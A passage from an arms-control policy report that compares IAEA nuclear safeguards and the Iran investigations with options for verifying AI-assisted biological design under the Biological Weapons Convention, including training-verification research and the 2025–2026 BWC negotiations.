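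A *data inventory* would help with the missing project. If the measurements of the second virus carry dates and sample numbers, inspectors can look for the same numbers in laboratory notebooks and freezers. Matching records would support the institute's account, but the inventory would still list only the data the institute chose to include.

Inspectors could use *computing logs* to check whether the declared work accounts for the computing the institute used. If the repeated run takes 70 hours and the logs for that month show 700, they could ask what the other 630 were for. The most likely answer is that the scientists trained several versions and kept the best one, which is normal practice. A cloud company's copy of the records would be more convincing than the institute's own.

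Inspectors could test the *model files* directly. If the adapted model makes much better predictions about the second virus than the public model it came from, it probably learned from data on that virus or a close relative. The test could confirm what the paper says about the training data, but it would not show why anyone wanted a model that could handle both viruses.

Inspectors could use *interviews* to investigate the work's purpose, which the BWC's ban depends on. They could ask the scientists separately who suggested the 12 proteins and what they expected to learn from them. Answers that agree in detail with each other and with the emails and notebooks of the time would be the best available evidence of purpose. Employees of a defence institute might be less open with an official in the room.

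With all five kinds of evidence, inspectors could reach a fairly confident view of the project in the paper. They could not establish that the institute had no other model, or that nobody had used this one for something else. In the nuclear negotiations, Germany objected that it is impossible in practice to determine the absence of something. The secretariat answered that the Agency did not claim to do this for a whole country, but that it should be possible at a specific location. That answer works for uranium, which is a physical material, but less well for a model, which can be copied. Even if inspectors could search every computer in the institute and found no second model, a copy might be in another building or another country.

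### Research on verifying AI training

Researchers have been working on ways to check developers' claims about how they trained their models, mainly very large ones. Yonadav Shavit's *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) proposed an early and influential design. Specialised AI chips would occasionally save a snapshot of the model in their memory, in a form that an inspector could retrieve later. Developers would keep enough information about each training run to prove how it had produced those snapshots. Governments would track the supply of chips so that nobody could build up a large unmonitored stock. Shavit deliberately excluded consumer devices, and he presented the design as a set of technical problems still to be solved.

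*Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) addresses one of those problems by proposing ways for a developer to convince a verifier that particular data produced a particular model. One test works because a model temporarily fits examples it has just been trained on better than comparable examples it has not seen. A verifier with saved versions of the model can therefore check whether a given piece of data was used at the stage the developer claims. In experiments, the procedures caught a wide variety of attempts to cheat, including all the attacks known from earlier work on a related problem.

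*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), by Baker, Kulp and colleagues, reviews ways to verify agreements on AI development and use involving thousands of high-end chips. It describes six largely independent approaches. One uses security features built into the chips, two use separate monitoring devices attached to them, and three rely on people, for example through whistleblower programmes. Baker, Kulp and colleagues think states could eventually verify an agreement with these methods, but report that many of the technologies have yet to be built or stress-tested.

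The largest biological models come close to that scale. If a high-end chip performs about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, a training run of 10²⁴ operations would take 1,000 of them 29 days. ESM3 and Evo 2 each took somewhat more computation than that. But if the Defence Medical Institute used 10²⁰ operations to adapt a model, it would need only one chip for about three days.

Random checks become much less efficient at that scale. The IAEA uses a simple formula to decide how many items to check in a store of nuclear material:

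*n = N × (1 − β^(1/D))*

Here *N* is the number of items, *D* is the number that would be defective if someone had diverted the amount of material in question, and *β* is the chance of missing all the defective items. Suppose inspectors wanted a 90% chance of finding an undeclared project in a data centre with 10,000 chips, each of which kept a reliable record of its work. Under this formula, they would need to check 23 chips if the project used 1,000, about 2,500 if it used eight, and 9,000 if it used one. They would also have to know that the data centre existed, and small clusters are hard to find.

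A developer's account of a small model is easier to check, because inspectors can repeat a three-day training job on one chip in full. Repeating a month's work on 1,000 chips would be far too expensive, so verifiers of large models can rerun only short stretches of the training. The methods of Choi and colleagues might therefore be easier to apply at the Defence Medical Institute than at a large AI company, provided the institute had kept the records. They would help inspectors confirm the history of a model that the institute had shown them, but a small model it had not shown them would be much harder to find than a large undeclared training run.

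### The case for visiting laboratories

Inspectors could concentrate instead on the laboratories that make and test the designs, since that work takes time, equipment and materials. The activities in Article 6.c suit these laboratories fairly well. Inspectors can see whether a laboratory has the containment equipment its declared work requires, or much more. Records of DNA orders and of parcels sent to partners count as production and shipping records. Freezers, incubators and trained staff are also harder to move in a day than files. Only the radiation detectors would be useless, and inspectors could use sequencing machines instead.

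Environmental samples would be more informative if the inspectors knew what to look for. If the institute handed over the sequences of its 60 designs, inspectors could compare them with DNA from benches and waste at the university laboratory. Many designed sequences do not occur in nature, so a match would be strong evidence that the laboratory had worked on that design. If the samples contained a designed sequence that was not on the list, inspectors would have reason to ask about it. To protect the institute's unpublished work, the two sides could agree to use software that reports only whether each sequence found is on the list.

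The results would be less durable and less clear than those from uranium. DNA breaks down, so a sample taken years later might show nothing. A design that differs from the natural protein in only a few places could be mistaken for ordinary variation, and busy laboratories also carry traces of earlier projects. Inspectors who found the 12 extra genes could show that the laboratory had handled them, which was already in the paper, but not whether they were really controls.

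Laboratory visits would also miss any team that designs proteins but never makes them. That may be acceptable if the aim is to catch a weapons programme before it has a weapon, but not if the worry is that a finished design could leak, because someone else could then make the protein in a laboratory that inspectors have no reason to visit.

Inspectors could combine the two kinds of visit, going selectively to a limited group of high-containment and biodefence laboratories, as the IAEA does on nuclear sites, and to a design team's offices only when its written answers left a question unresolved. States would probably resist the selective visits more strongly, having argued at length about visits during the failed BWC protocol negotiations. Both countries in the vaccine project would also have to take part. If Uratopia stayed outside the agreement, inspectors could question the designers in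 Ruritania but would have no right to enter the laboratory where the university makes the proteins.

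## Computer modelling of nuclear weapons and the limits of the Protocol

The IAEA expects Ruritania to declare its university's reactor software. But if Ruritania's defence ministry wrote a program to simulate a nuclear explosion, the research clause would not require Ruritania to declare it, because the clause covers research on the fuel cycle and designing a bomb is not part of the fuel cycle. This is the most important gap in the Protocol for biology, because simulating a bomb is the closest nuclear parallel to designing a biological weapon on a computer.

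The gap is understandable, because a state without nuclear weapons has promised in the NPT not to make them, and requiring it to declare bomb design would mean requiring it to admit breaking that promise. But a research declaration is useful largely because other information can contradict it. A leaked memo about the ministry's program would not contradict Ruritania's declaration, since Ruritania had no duty to mention the program. The Agency would need some other ground for asking about it, and lawyers disagree about whether it has one.

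### Whether the Agency may investigate weapon design

On the narrow reading, the Agency may investigate weapon work only if it is connected to nuclear material. The standard safeguards agreement applies safeguards "for the exclusive purpose of verifying" that nuclear material is not diverted to weapons, and a simulation contains no material to divert. Daniel Joyner, an American law professor, has argued similarly that the Agency had no mandate to report on Iranian work without a direct link to nuclear material. He debated the Agency's legal standards with Andreas Persbo and Christopher Ford, a former US official who reprinted the exchange in *IAEA Legal Standards* (2012). In a legal history for the Hudson Institute, Ford wrote that such challenges had so far been unpersuasive.

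The broad reading relies on the IAEA's Statute, which gives inspectors "access at all times to all places and data and to any person". Pierre Goldschmidt, a former head of the Agency's safeguards department, points out in *IAEA Safeguards* (2008) that the NPT requires safeguards agreements to be in accordance with the Statute, and concludes that an agreement cannot override it. But the Statute grants this access only as far as inspectors need it to account for nuclear material and to check compliance with promises against military use. Goldschmidt also reports that the Agency's secretariat has in practice felt unable to use these powers.

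He cites a commission on the Agency's future, which recommended in 2008 that the Agency's existing powers "should be interpreted" to include inspecting for signs of weapon development. This suggests that not everyone already interpreted them that way.

The Agency leans towards the broad reading. In the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement and relevant provisions of Security Council* (2011), a report on Iran, Director General Yukiya Amano wrote that the Agency looks for indicators of weapon development in every state with a comprehensive safeguards agreement. He added that since 1992 the Board had repeatedly confirmed the Agency's duty to check for undeclared nuclear activities as well as diverted material. The two sides still disagree about whether a simulation is a nuclear activity in this sense.

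The Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* argues that it is misleading to say the Agency verifies safeguards agreements but not the NPT, because a state that breaks its safeguards agreement also breaks the treaty. This is true, but a state that simulates a bomb without using any nuclear material may not have broken its safeguards agreement.

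In Iran, the Agency looked for a link to nuclear material. It had documents about two projects, one to produce uranium compounds and one to fit a new payload to a missile. In May 2008 it could not show Iran that the two were connected. It later saw documents that did connect them, and Amano's report presents this as a link between nuclear material and the payload work. Such a link weakens the narrow objection, but a simulation that nobody has connected to any nuclear material remains the hard case.

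### Goldschmidt's proposal for more authority

Goldschmidt proposed that the Security Council end the uncertainty in advance by adopting a general resolution that would apply to any state the IAEA found in breach of its safeguards agreement. If the Agency asked, the Council would require the state to accept a "Temporary Complementary Protocol", which would remain in force until the Agency's questions had been answered.

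Under this protocol the Agency could interview people and record the interviews, examine original documents, take photographs and bring in outside experts. The state would have 24 hours to supply information the Agency asked for. If the Director General could not report full cooperation within 60 days, the Council would order the state to suspend enrichment and reprocessing work, including research. If the state still refused, every other country would have to stop military cooperation with it.

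Goldschmidt based his case for these powers on the Agency's difficulties in Iran. At an undeclared place, inspectors must start with environmental samples, which are of little use if the work involved no nuclear material. He writes that the Agency therefore arranged a voluntary "visit" to the Parchin military complex instead of requesting complementary access, because inspectors on a visit could at least look around. Iran let them choose one of four areas and five buildings within it. The places the Agency picked on its visits in 2005 did not include the building it later suspected.

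The Security Council has not adopted the scheme. It would have been hard to pass because the five permanent members would have had to give up some of their freedom to protect a friendly state. The scheme also keeps the definition of research largely unchanged. Goldschmidt wanted an offending state to declare its past fuel-cycle research back to the date it joined the NPT, but he relied on the wider access rights to uncover weapon work.

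### What the Agency alleged about Iran

According to Amano's November 2011 report, two member states had told the Agency that Iran carried out computer studies of a nuclear explosive device in 2008 and 2009. The Agency had seen the results and did not know what use such studies could have apart from a nuclear explosive.

The Agency also had less direct evidence. One member state reported that Iranian representatives had asked a foreign institute in 1997 for training in relevant kinds of calculation. Iran replied in 2008 that there was no evidence for this. Other information suggested that a defence organisation had planned a calculation centre in 2005 and asked a university for help. The Agency's staff also found papers by Iranian university researchers on related subjects, but the report acknowledges that such studies are common in reactor physics and conventional weapons research.

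Much of the wider case rested on what the Agency called the "alleged studies documentation", which it learned of in 2005. One member state had supplied videos and more than a thousand pages of letters, reports, drawings and presentations. The Agency questioned that state about its sources and its forensic tests on the documents. More than ten other states supplied information on purchases, travel and finances, among other things. The Agency also used satellite images, published papers and its own interviews, including one with a member of the secret network that had sold nuclear technology to Iran.

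Iran responded to the documents in May 2008 with a 117-page assessment, in which it confirmed some names, places and organisations but called the documents forged and the data fabricated. It also argued that electronic files are easy to alter. The Agency thought forgery unlikely because the documents were so numerous and complex.

That answer is reasonable for the documents the Agency had in 2005, but those documents could not have described computer studies from 2008 and 2009. The allegation about the later studies depended on two unnamed states, and outsiders cannot tell how independent they were of each other. Some critics distrusted the whole exercise. An opinion article published by PBS (2011) accused Amano of steadily politicising the Agency since he took office in 2009.

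The Agency had unusually strong power to demand answers from Iran. In June 2010 the Security Council had reaffirmed that Iran must give the Agency prompt access to all the sites, equipment, people and documents it asked for. The dispute over the ordinary safeguards agreement therefore mattered less in Iran than it would in a country on which the Council had made no such demand.

### The assessment of December 2015

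In July 2015, on the day Iran concluded its nuclear deal with six world powers, it also agreed with the IAEA on a timetable for settling the outstanding questions about its nuclear programme by the end of the year. Iran sent written explanations in August, the IAEA replied with questions in September, and the two sides held a series of meetings. The IAEA's *Final Assessment on Past and Present Outstanding Issues regarding Iran's Nuclear Programme* (2015) reports the results.

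Iran said that the modelling studies had never taken place. It attributed some of the published papers to a named person who had written a doctoral thesis on the subject, and it showed the Agency the thesis. The Agency noticed that the published papers shared some wording and numerical values with the studies that member states had described. Iran said it could not discuss simulations of conventional explosives because the work was too closely tied to its conventional forces.

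The IAEA (2015) concluded that Iran had carried out computer modelling of a nuclear explosive device before 2004 and again between 2005 and 2009. It described the calculations as incomplete and fragmented and noted that some of the modelling could also apply to conventional explosives.

The IAEA concluded overall that Iran had made a coordinated effort on work relevant to a nuclear explosive before the end of 2003, and that some activities continued afterwards without coordination. It assessed that none of this work had gone beyond feasibility studies, scientific studies and the acquisition of certain skills. It found no credible sign of relevant work after 2009, or of nuclear material being diverted in connection with any of this work.

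World Nuclear News reported in *IAEA adopts final assessment on Iranian nuclear program* that the Board responded that December with a resolution closing its consideration of the matter. Iran Watch objected in *Questions Remain in "Final" Report on Iran's Alleged Weapons Work* that the Agency had merely repeated its 2011 evidence for most of the 12 issues. The criticism is fair for several issues, on which the Agency itself reported receiving nothing new. But the Agency did have additional information on modelling, including a member state's report of a related project in 2009.

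The assessment's evidence for the modelling came from member states, published papers and conversations with Iranian officials. It does not describe inspectors examining an Iranian computer or running an Iranian program. The Agency had more than a thousand pages of documents about the wider programme, yet it reached its final assessment ten years after learning of them.

The usual safeguards tools contributed little. In 2011 inspectors measured 19.8 kg less material at a Tehran laboratory than the 270.7 kg its operator had declared. The Agency reassessed the discrepancy in 2014 and concluded that the amount of uranium involved was within the uncertainty of the accounts. It also judged that any nuclear material available to the weapons project would have been too little to show up in the accounts.

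A visit also failed to settle whether Iran had tested explosives at Parchin, as the Agency suspected. The Agency asked to see a particular building there in February 2012 but did not get access until September 2015. Meanwhile, satellite images showed Iran altering the building, demolishing others nearby and scraping the ground. Samples contained two particles that appeared to be processed uranium, too few to show that anyone had used nuclear material. The Agency reported that Iran's work at the site had seriously undermined its ability to verify what had happened. Deleting a computer program would have taken far less effort and would not have shown up in satellite images.

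### Section T

The 2015 deal, formally the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action, restricted bomb design work directly. In Section T of its first annex, Iran promised not to engage in "designing, developing, acquiring, or using computer models to simulate nuclear explosive devices". The section also banned certain explosive, diagnostic and neutron equipment. For two of these categories of equipment, a commission of the deal's parties could approve non-nuclear uses under monitoring. The ban on computer models had no such exception and no end date.

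Governments can therefore agree to a one-line ban on a kind of computation. But Section T did not require Iran to declare anything about its computer modelling, and it gave inspectors no specific right to look at programs or data.

The Carnegie Endowment (2015) noted soon after the deal that the Agency was not a party to it and would act on its own legal authority, although some of its new tasks went further than its earlier arrangements with Iran. The Agency's role became a public dispute in September 2017, when Amano told Reuters that its tools for checking Section T were limited. He said Iran had promised declarations or access in other sections, but he saw no such promise in this one. Russia held that Section T was outside the Agency's mandate. Nikki Haley, the US ambassador to the United Nations, answered that without inspections the deal was an empty promise.

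The deal's text arguably allowed inspections to check for bomb simulations. Section T banned such simulations, and another section let the Agency request access to undeclared places if it was concerned about activities inconsistent with the deal. If Iran objected, the procedure could take up to 24 days. David Albright, a former weapons inspector, and Olli Heinonen, Goldschmidt's successor at the Agency, wanted inspectors to visit military sites to check compliance with Section T. In its report that November, the Agency listed Section T among the commitments it was verifying but did not describe how.

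Visits would have helped most with the banned equipment, such as specialised cameras, and much less with the computer models. Even if Russia had accepted the Agency's mandate, someone would still have had to identify which computers to examine.

### What became of the deal and Iran's Protocol

President Trump withdrew the United States from the deal in May 2018, a week after Israel's prime minister presented files that Israeli agents had taken from a warehouse in Tehran. The IAEA (2018) restated its 2015 findings the day after the presentation. Iran began to exceed the deal's limits in 2019.

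Iran signed an Additional Protocol in December 2003 and applied it voluntarily until February 2006, but never brought it into force. It applied the Protocol again from January 2016 under the 2015 nuclear deal, then stopped on 23 February 2021 and had not resumed by the end of 2025.

In June 2025 the IAEA Board found Iran in breach of its safeguards obligations. Israel attacked Iranian nuclear sites the next day, and the United States joined in later that month. Iran then passed a law suspending cooperation with the Agency. In September Britain, France and Germany used a procedure linked to the deal to restore UN sanctions. Iran, Russia and China rejected this as invalid, and in October Iran declared that the deal's restrictions had expired. Section T was no longer part of a working agreement, and the parties had never agreed how to verify it.

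The second period of modelling the Agency identified ran from 2005 to 2009, and Iran applied the Protocol for only a small part of it. If Iran had applied the Protocol for longer, inspectors would have had more access, but Iran would still not have had to declare a simulation of a bomb.

### A similar ban for biodesign

States could write a biological counterpart to Section T that prohibited using computer models to design biological weapons, but they would have more trouble deciding what it covered. The Agency judged that some of the modelling attributed to Iran had no use except in a nuclear explosive. But protein software can be used to develop a vaccine or a weapon, so an inspector with the program and its results might still be unable to tell whether anyone had broken the rule.

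The ban would then depend on intent. Acton (2009) warns in *The Problem with Nuclear Mind Reading* against relying on intent even in the nuclear field. He argues that IAEA investigators cannot assess a state's intentions, and that emphasizing intentions leads to arguments about ambiguous activities that cannot be resolved and makes decisive action less likely.

A duty to declare could avoid part of this problem if it were broader than the ban. Suppose a former employee of Ruritania's Defence Medical Institute gives an inspectorate emails about a second project, in which the institute adapted its model for a dangerous virus. If Ruritania must declare every project in its defence laboratories that adapts a model for viral proteins, it has broken that duty by leaving this one out, whether the scientists wanted a vaccine or a weapon. The inspectorate can ask about the omission without accusing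 anyone of making weapons. If the definition excluded weapon design, as the nuclear one does, Ruritania could answer that the project was outside the inspectorate's remit.

A state designing a weapon would declare the project as something else or not declare it at all. But it would then have to keep its staff, emails and budgets consistent with the false story, and any of these could reveal the deception.

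A biological inspectorate would also need to be able to use such evidence. In the Iranian case, the Agency had to judge whether the documents were genuine, compare them with information from other states, and find people who had been involved. An inspectorate staffed only with microbiologists and programmers would struggle to do this. It would need a way to receive information from governments and individuals, analysts who could spot a forgery, and a clear right to interview scientists.

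### Whether one contested case proves much

Iran still denies the modelling, and most of the evidence remains secret. Critics could reasonably object that a single disputed case is a poor basis for designing a verification system.

Other cases point the same way, however. In September 1991, inspectors in Baghdad found documents on Iraq's weapon design, and Iraqi guards held them in a car park for four days when they refused to hand the papers back. In January 2004 the Agency's experts reviewed weapon design information that Libya had received from the same network that supplied Iran. According to Amano's report, a member state later showed them electronic files from computers seized from the network's members. In each case the evidence of design work came from records that somebody had found or handed over. (The seized computers show that digital evidence can be valuable, but investigators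 had first worked out whose computers to take.)

These cases are a biased sample because each became known through documents or informants. If another country simulated a bomb and nothing leaked, it would not be on the list, so the cases cannot show how often documents and informants reveal such work. They may make this kind of evidence look more reliable than it is.

They also provide little evidence about whether technical checks on computers could work, because the Agency never had an agreed right to make them. The alleged Iranian work presumably ran on state-controlled machines, whereas a design team in 2026 may rent computing from a company that keeps its own logs.

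The Iranian case therefore suggests only that banning a kind of computation does not provide a way to detect violations, and that investigators have in practice depended on people and documents. Governments could test whether access to computers would help investigators do better, and they need not wait for another case like Iran's. One team could hide a harmless practice project among a cooperating institute's ordinary design work, and another could try to find it using only the records and access that a treaty might realistically allow.

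## Treaty authority, institutions and confidentiality

Governments could run a practice search like that without a new treaty, because the institute would have agreed to it. A real inquiry needs more legal and institutional support. When the IAEA questions a research declaration, it relies on a binding agreement, a Board that can find the state in breach, a paid inspectorate, and confidentiality rules that make states more willing to disclose details. The BWC is also a binding treaty, but it has almost nothing like the other three.

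### Authority and staff

A state that leaves out research it should have declared breaks its Additional Protocol. Under the IAEA's Statute, inspectors report a breach to the Director General, who passes the report to the Board of Governors. The Board calls on the state to remedy the breach and reports it to all the Agency's members, the UN Security Council and the General Assembly. The Board can also suspend the Agency's technical help.

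The IAEA's Board of Governors has 35 members and decides most questions by majority vote. In June 2025, 19 of them voted to find Iran in breach of its safeguards obligations, and three voted against. Members of the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) decide by consensus, so a single objection could block a similar decision.

A finding does not make a state comply. A year later, France, Germany, the United Kingdom and the United States brought another resolution on Iran to the IAEA Board of Governors, with a statement that the UK government published as *NPT Safeguards Agreement with Iran* (2026). On 10 June the Board adopted *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026), which still refers to "long outstanding safeguards issues".

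A BWC member that suspects another of cheating can ask for consultations under Article V or complain under Article VI to the Security Council, where any permanent member can veto an investigation of itself. Russia made the first Article VI complaint in 2022, about US-supported laboratories in Ukraine. Only China voted with Russia for an investigation, and the United States, Britain and France voted against.

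The two treaties also differ greatly in staffing. The IAEA spends roughly €150 million a year from its regular budget on safeguards, and its safeguards department employs several hundred people. The BWC has an Implementation Support Unit, which organises meetings and circulates members' reports. The unit started with three full-time posts and has a fourth until 2027, according to the *Draft final report of the Working Group* (2025), written by the chairman of a group of BWC member states that is trying to strengthen the treaty.

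Interpreting a research entry requires IAEA staff. *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (IAEA, 2025) describes how the Agency's analysts map the routes by which a state could obtain material for a weapon. They sort these routes by how long they would take: two years or less, two to five years, or five years or more. Shorter routes get more checks. The analysts also reassess a state's ability to develop enrichment, reactors and reprocessing, and a new entry on laser enrichment could plausibly change that judgement.

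A biological agency could group countries in the same way, but it would learn little from doing so. Most countries with a modern vaccine industry would probably fall into the group with the shortest timeline, whether or not they had ever used an AI model.

### Which states have accepted the Protocol

The IAEA reported that 144 of the 191 states with safeguards agreements also had an Additional Protocol in force on 30 June 2025. Guinea and Somalia have joined since. By June 2026, 140 states had both a comprehensive safeguards agreement and a Protocol, according to *IAEA6月理事会(議題5(c) 2025年保障措置実施報告(SIR))ステートメント*, a statement by Japan's mission in Vienna. The five nuclear-weapon states and India, which have other kinds of safeguards agreement, bring the total to 146.

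Neither newcomer had a safeguards agreement at the end of 2024, according to the Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor's *The obligation to have Safeguards Agreements and Additional Protocols with the IAEA*. The number of states with a safeguards agreement but no Protocol therefore appears not to have fallen below 47.

The main holdouts include Brazil, Argentina, Egypt, Saudi Arabia and Syria. Brazil guards the design of its centrifuges and is developing a reactor for a submarine. It has also said since 2008 that it will not accept further duties until the nuclear-weapon states make progress on disarmament. Argentina shares an inspection system with Brazil and has not signed a Protocol on its own. Egypt refuses to sign one while Israel remains outside the NPT. Algeria signed a Protocol in 2018 but had not brought it into force by the end of 2024, according to the IAEA's *Conclusion of Additional Protocols*,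 and Iran's position is similar.

Saudi Arabia resisted years of American pressure to accept the Protocol in return for reactor technology. In the year to June 2025, however, it gave up an arrangement that had suspended most of its reporting and the Agency's right to verify. The arrangement is for states with very little nuclear material.

In a statement published by its diplomatic service, the EEAS, the EU calls a comprehensive safeguards agreement and an Additional Protocol together the current verification standard under the NPT. But the IAEA Board can't impose a Protocol on a state that has not accepted one. A biological agreement would face the same problem, and probably some of the same arguments about industrial secrets and neighbours who have not joined.

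All five nuclear-weapon states have Protocols, mostly on narrower terms than the model text. The United Kingdom has to declare fuel-cycle research only if it is relevant to a state without nuclear weapons. It could therefore leave out a British study of a new centrifuge for British use, but would have to declare joint work with a company in a non-nuclear-weapon state. Britain may lawfully have nuclear weapons, so the Agency has no reason to look for a secret British programme, but it does want to know whether British research helps someone else acquire them. France, Russia and China also built their Protocols largely around dealings with non-nuclear-weapon states. The United States accepted the whole model text, subject to its national security exclusion. India's Protocol mostly covers exports.

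A biological agreement could not copy this bargain, because the BWC allows no country to keep biological weapons. The United States and China, where most of the leading AI companies are based, would have the same duties as every other member. In August 2026, India asked for explicit language suggesting that members apply any verification arrangements in an "equal and non-discriminatory manner", according to CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026), a set of daily reports by Richard Guthrie, who has covered BWC meetings for two decades.

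### What the confidence-building forms ask

Members of the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) agreed on the first confidence-building measures (CBMs) in 1986 and expanded them in 1991. The commitment is political, and a state that submits nothing faces no penalty. The CBM forms cover high-containment laboratories, biodefence programmes, unusual outbreaks of disease, publication of research, national laws, past weapons and defence programmes, and vaccine factories.

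The biodefence form comes closest to a nuclear research declaration. A state gives its programme's objectives, funding and main areas of research, and says whether it uses contractors. For each main facility, it gives the location, the laboratory floor area at each containment level, the number of staff and their scientific disciplines. It also describes the work there and lists the papers staff published in the past year. On another form, the state describes its general policy on publishing biological research.

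The Defence Medical Institute's vaccine project would already belong on the biodefence form. Ruritania could mention the protein model in its summary of the work, but the form has no questions about models, training data or computing. Floor area in square metres is a reasonable measure for a containment suite, but not a very informative one for a modelling team in an office. EvolutionaryScale, the company that developed ESM3, would not appear on the form.

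### Who reads the answers

Article 15 of the Additional Protocol requires the IAEA to maintain a "stringent regime" to protect commercial, technological and industrial secrets and other confidential information. The regime must cover how staff handle information, the secrecy terms of their employment, and what happens after an alleged breach. The Board approves the rules and reviews them periodically. Other governments do not routinely receive a state's research declaration, although the Agency can tell the Board about specific problems, as it did with South Korea.

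Confidence-building measure (CBM) reports under the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) go to every other party. The convention had 190 parties by the end of 2025, according to SIPRI's *Biological weapons and health security threats*, so anything a state declared in its report would reach 189 other governments, including any it regarded as enemies.

Suppose the institute adapts its model for a dangerous virus to design a vaccine. In a confidential declaration, Ruritania could name the virus, the model it started from, the source of the training data and the number of designs. In a circulated report, it would more likely write only "computational design of vaccine proteins". An enemy might learn from the fuller answer which disease Ruritania's soldiers were not yet protected against. A company that supplied the data would also object to handing its plans to competitors' governments.

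States have left sensitive biodefence work out of these reports before. In September 2001 the *New York Times* revealed several secret American projects, including one that built a small germ factory from commercially available parts to see whether a terrorist could do the same. The United States had not mentioned the projects in its CBM reports. It considered the work defensive and lawful, and may well have been right, but other members had no way to judge.

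Confidentiality also prevents outsiders from checking declarations. Some governments publish their CBM reports, so academics and journalists can compare them with scientific papers and patents, much as Stiefel and colleagues propose. Nobody outside the IAEA can do this with a nuclear research declaration, so the system depends on the Agency's own analysts. Four people in Geneva could not analyze thousands of confidential biodesign entries, even if members gave them the authority.

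The Chemical Weapons Convention takes a middle approach, in which its secretariat collects declarations and routinely passes them to other members, who must protect any confidential information. For biodesign, a state could publish the team's name, sponsor and foreign partners, but report the virus, the data and the model's history only to a secretariat. Outsiders could then still do some checking without seeing the details most useful to a weapons programme. This would still require an institution that states trusted with the confidential details.

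### The protocol that failed in 2001

BWC members nearly created such an institution. A special conference in 1994 set up the Ad Hoc Group, which negotiated a binding protocol from 1995 to 2001. In March 2001 its chairman, Tibor Tóth of Hungary, offered a complete compromise text of about 200 pages.

Under that draft, states would have declared their biodefence programmes, high-containment laboratories, vaccine plants and certain work with listed pathogens and toxins. A new organisation with a technical secretariat would have received the declarations and protected confidential information. Its staff would have visited randomly selected declared facilities, mainly to encourage accurate declarations, and could have asked a state to clarify a doubtful entry. A member that suspected a violation could have requested an investigation of a facility or of an unusual outbreak.

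The random visits would have gone further than the nuclear rule for research outside nuclear sites, which lets the IAEA seek access only to resolve a question or an inconsistency. But the host state would have decided how much access to give. The draft dealt with laboratories, organisms and production, so it might have covered a design team inside a biodefence programme, but generally not a company that did all its work on computers.

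On 25 July 2001 the American ambassador, Donald Mahley, told the group that the United States could not support the draft, even with changes. His main objections were that the protocol would not improve the ability to verify compliance and would do little to deter a country that wanted biological weapons, that visits could expose biodefence work and confidential business information, and that the agreement might weaken export controls on biological equipment. Negotiations stopped soon afterwards.

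Defenders of the draft replied that nobody had promised certainty, but that declarations and visits would give other states specific grounds for questions and force a government running a secret programme to maintain a false account of it for years. They pointed out that managed access could protect secrets and that drug companies were already subject to intrusive inspections by health regulators. Some also complained that the United States had pushed for weaker provisions during the talks and then rejected the result as too weak.

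The American position was not contradictory, though the last complaint has some force. Visitors could miss a weapons programme in two days and still learn how a company makes its vaccine. AI biodesign makes it even harder to detect weapons work and to protect trade secrets. The defenders' modest claim, that declarations give other states grounds to ask questions, is stronger.

### The Working Group's draft report

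Members took 21 years to put verification back on the agenda. In 2022 the Ninth Review Conference, one of the members' five-yearly reviews of the treaty, created the current Working Group and allowed it to consider legally binding measures. The group also works by consensus.

The October 2025 chairman's draft from the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) Working Group would set up another group to develop a verification system. The new group would consider mandatory declarations, visits, investigations and the possible creation of a dedicated organisation. The draft says the declarations should be "harmonized" with existing and future confidence-building measures (CBMs), and that CBMs should not substitute for verification. Member states would begin a separate review of the CBMs in 2027 and repeat it every five years. The Implementation Support Unit would grow to seven people.

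The Working Group's members hoped to finish their work in December 2025 but failed. The Trench's *A very thin gruel, indeed* recounts that Russia then blocked the agenda of the annual Meeting of States Parties, which closed after one day. The group scheduled three more one-week sessions for 2026.

At the first meeting, in February, delegations clearly agreed on creating the verification group but not on what it should do, according to CBW Events' *The Eighth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026). Some insisted that a verification system could work only if it was legally binding. Others wanted to consider a mixture of binding and voluntary measures. The United States wanted to restrict verification to Articles I and II, which ban biological weapons and require states to destroy any they have. Many delegations resisted, some because they wanted verification to cover the treaty's promises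 on peaceful cooperation too.

When the group met again in August, its chairman, Frederico Duque Estrada Meyer of Brazil, opened by warning about reports that researchers had used AI to design viruses not previously seen in nature. The negotiation was mostly about wording. The United States raised questions about the phrase "legally-binding". Russia pressed for the CBM review to consider proposals already made, including its own on military laboratories abroad. CBW Events identifies Iran and Russia as the two delegations that had raised objections in recent sessions, while the vast majority broadly supported the draft's direction.

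By the last day, 21 August, delegations had agreed on the whole CBM section and almost all of the list of topics for the verification group. They had agreed, formally or informally, on 93.5% of the report's text, up from 75% in February. None of this binds anyone until the group adopts the entire report. CBW Events' *The final day of the penultimate session and some reflections* (2026) reports that Leonardo Bencini, the Italian ambassador who presided over the 2022 conference, warned that without agreement "the whole process risks imploding". Some delegates were already openly asking whether another forum might do better, and Guthrie suggests the 1925 Geneva Protocol, which bans the use of biological weapons.

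The last session is due from 7 to 11 December 2026. The Meeting of States Parties, from 14 to 16 December, will set the dates for the Tenth Review Conference in 2027. Unless members call a special conference sooner, the proposed verification group would report to the Eleventh Review Conference, expected in 2032, so rules on AI models would be years away even if everything goes well.

### The American proposal for AI verification

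On 23 September 2025 President Trump told the UN General Assembly that his administration would lead an international effort to enforce the BWC by "pioneering an AI verification system that ...". This surprised diplomats because the United States had mostly avoided discussing verification since 2001. At the General Assembly's disarmament committee, the United States later encouraged other countries to join the initiative, according to SIPRI.

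Analysts disagreed about how seriously to take the proposal. *For Bioweapons Experts, Trump's UN Speech Presents a Window of Opportunity* (Fluegel, 2025) urged BWC members to spend less time studying its details and to use the political opening. The Trench was sceptical because the US government had published no plan and submitted no working paper to the December meetings.

At a US side event in Geneva on 15 December, Thomas DiNanno, the under secretary of state for arms control, said AI could help states fill in their CBM forms, flag worrying research, monitor supply chains and screen orders for synthetic DNA. He said AI might "possibly support eventual verification measures". The Trench reports that he and his colleagues avoided an audience member's questions about how anyone would test such a system or keep states' confidence in it.

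The ideas on DiNanno's list are reasonable, but most would help governments manage their own laboratories and paperwork, and none would give an outside body a right to information. CBW Events' daily reports on the February 2026 session, and its later reports on August, describe American positions on the scope and legal status of verification but mention no proposal for the AI system. Fluegel's argument for using the opening was sensible in December 2025, but it would be stronger if the United States had since made a proposal.

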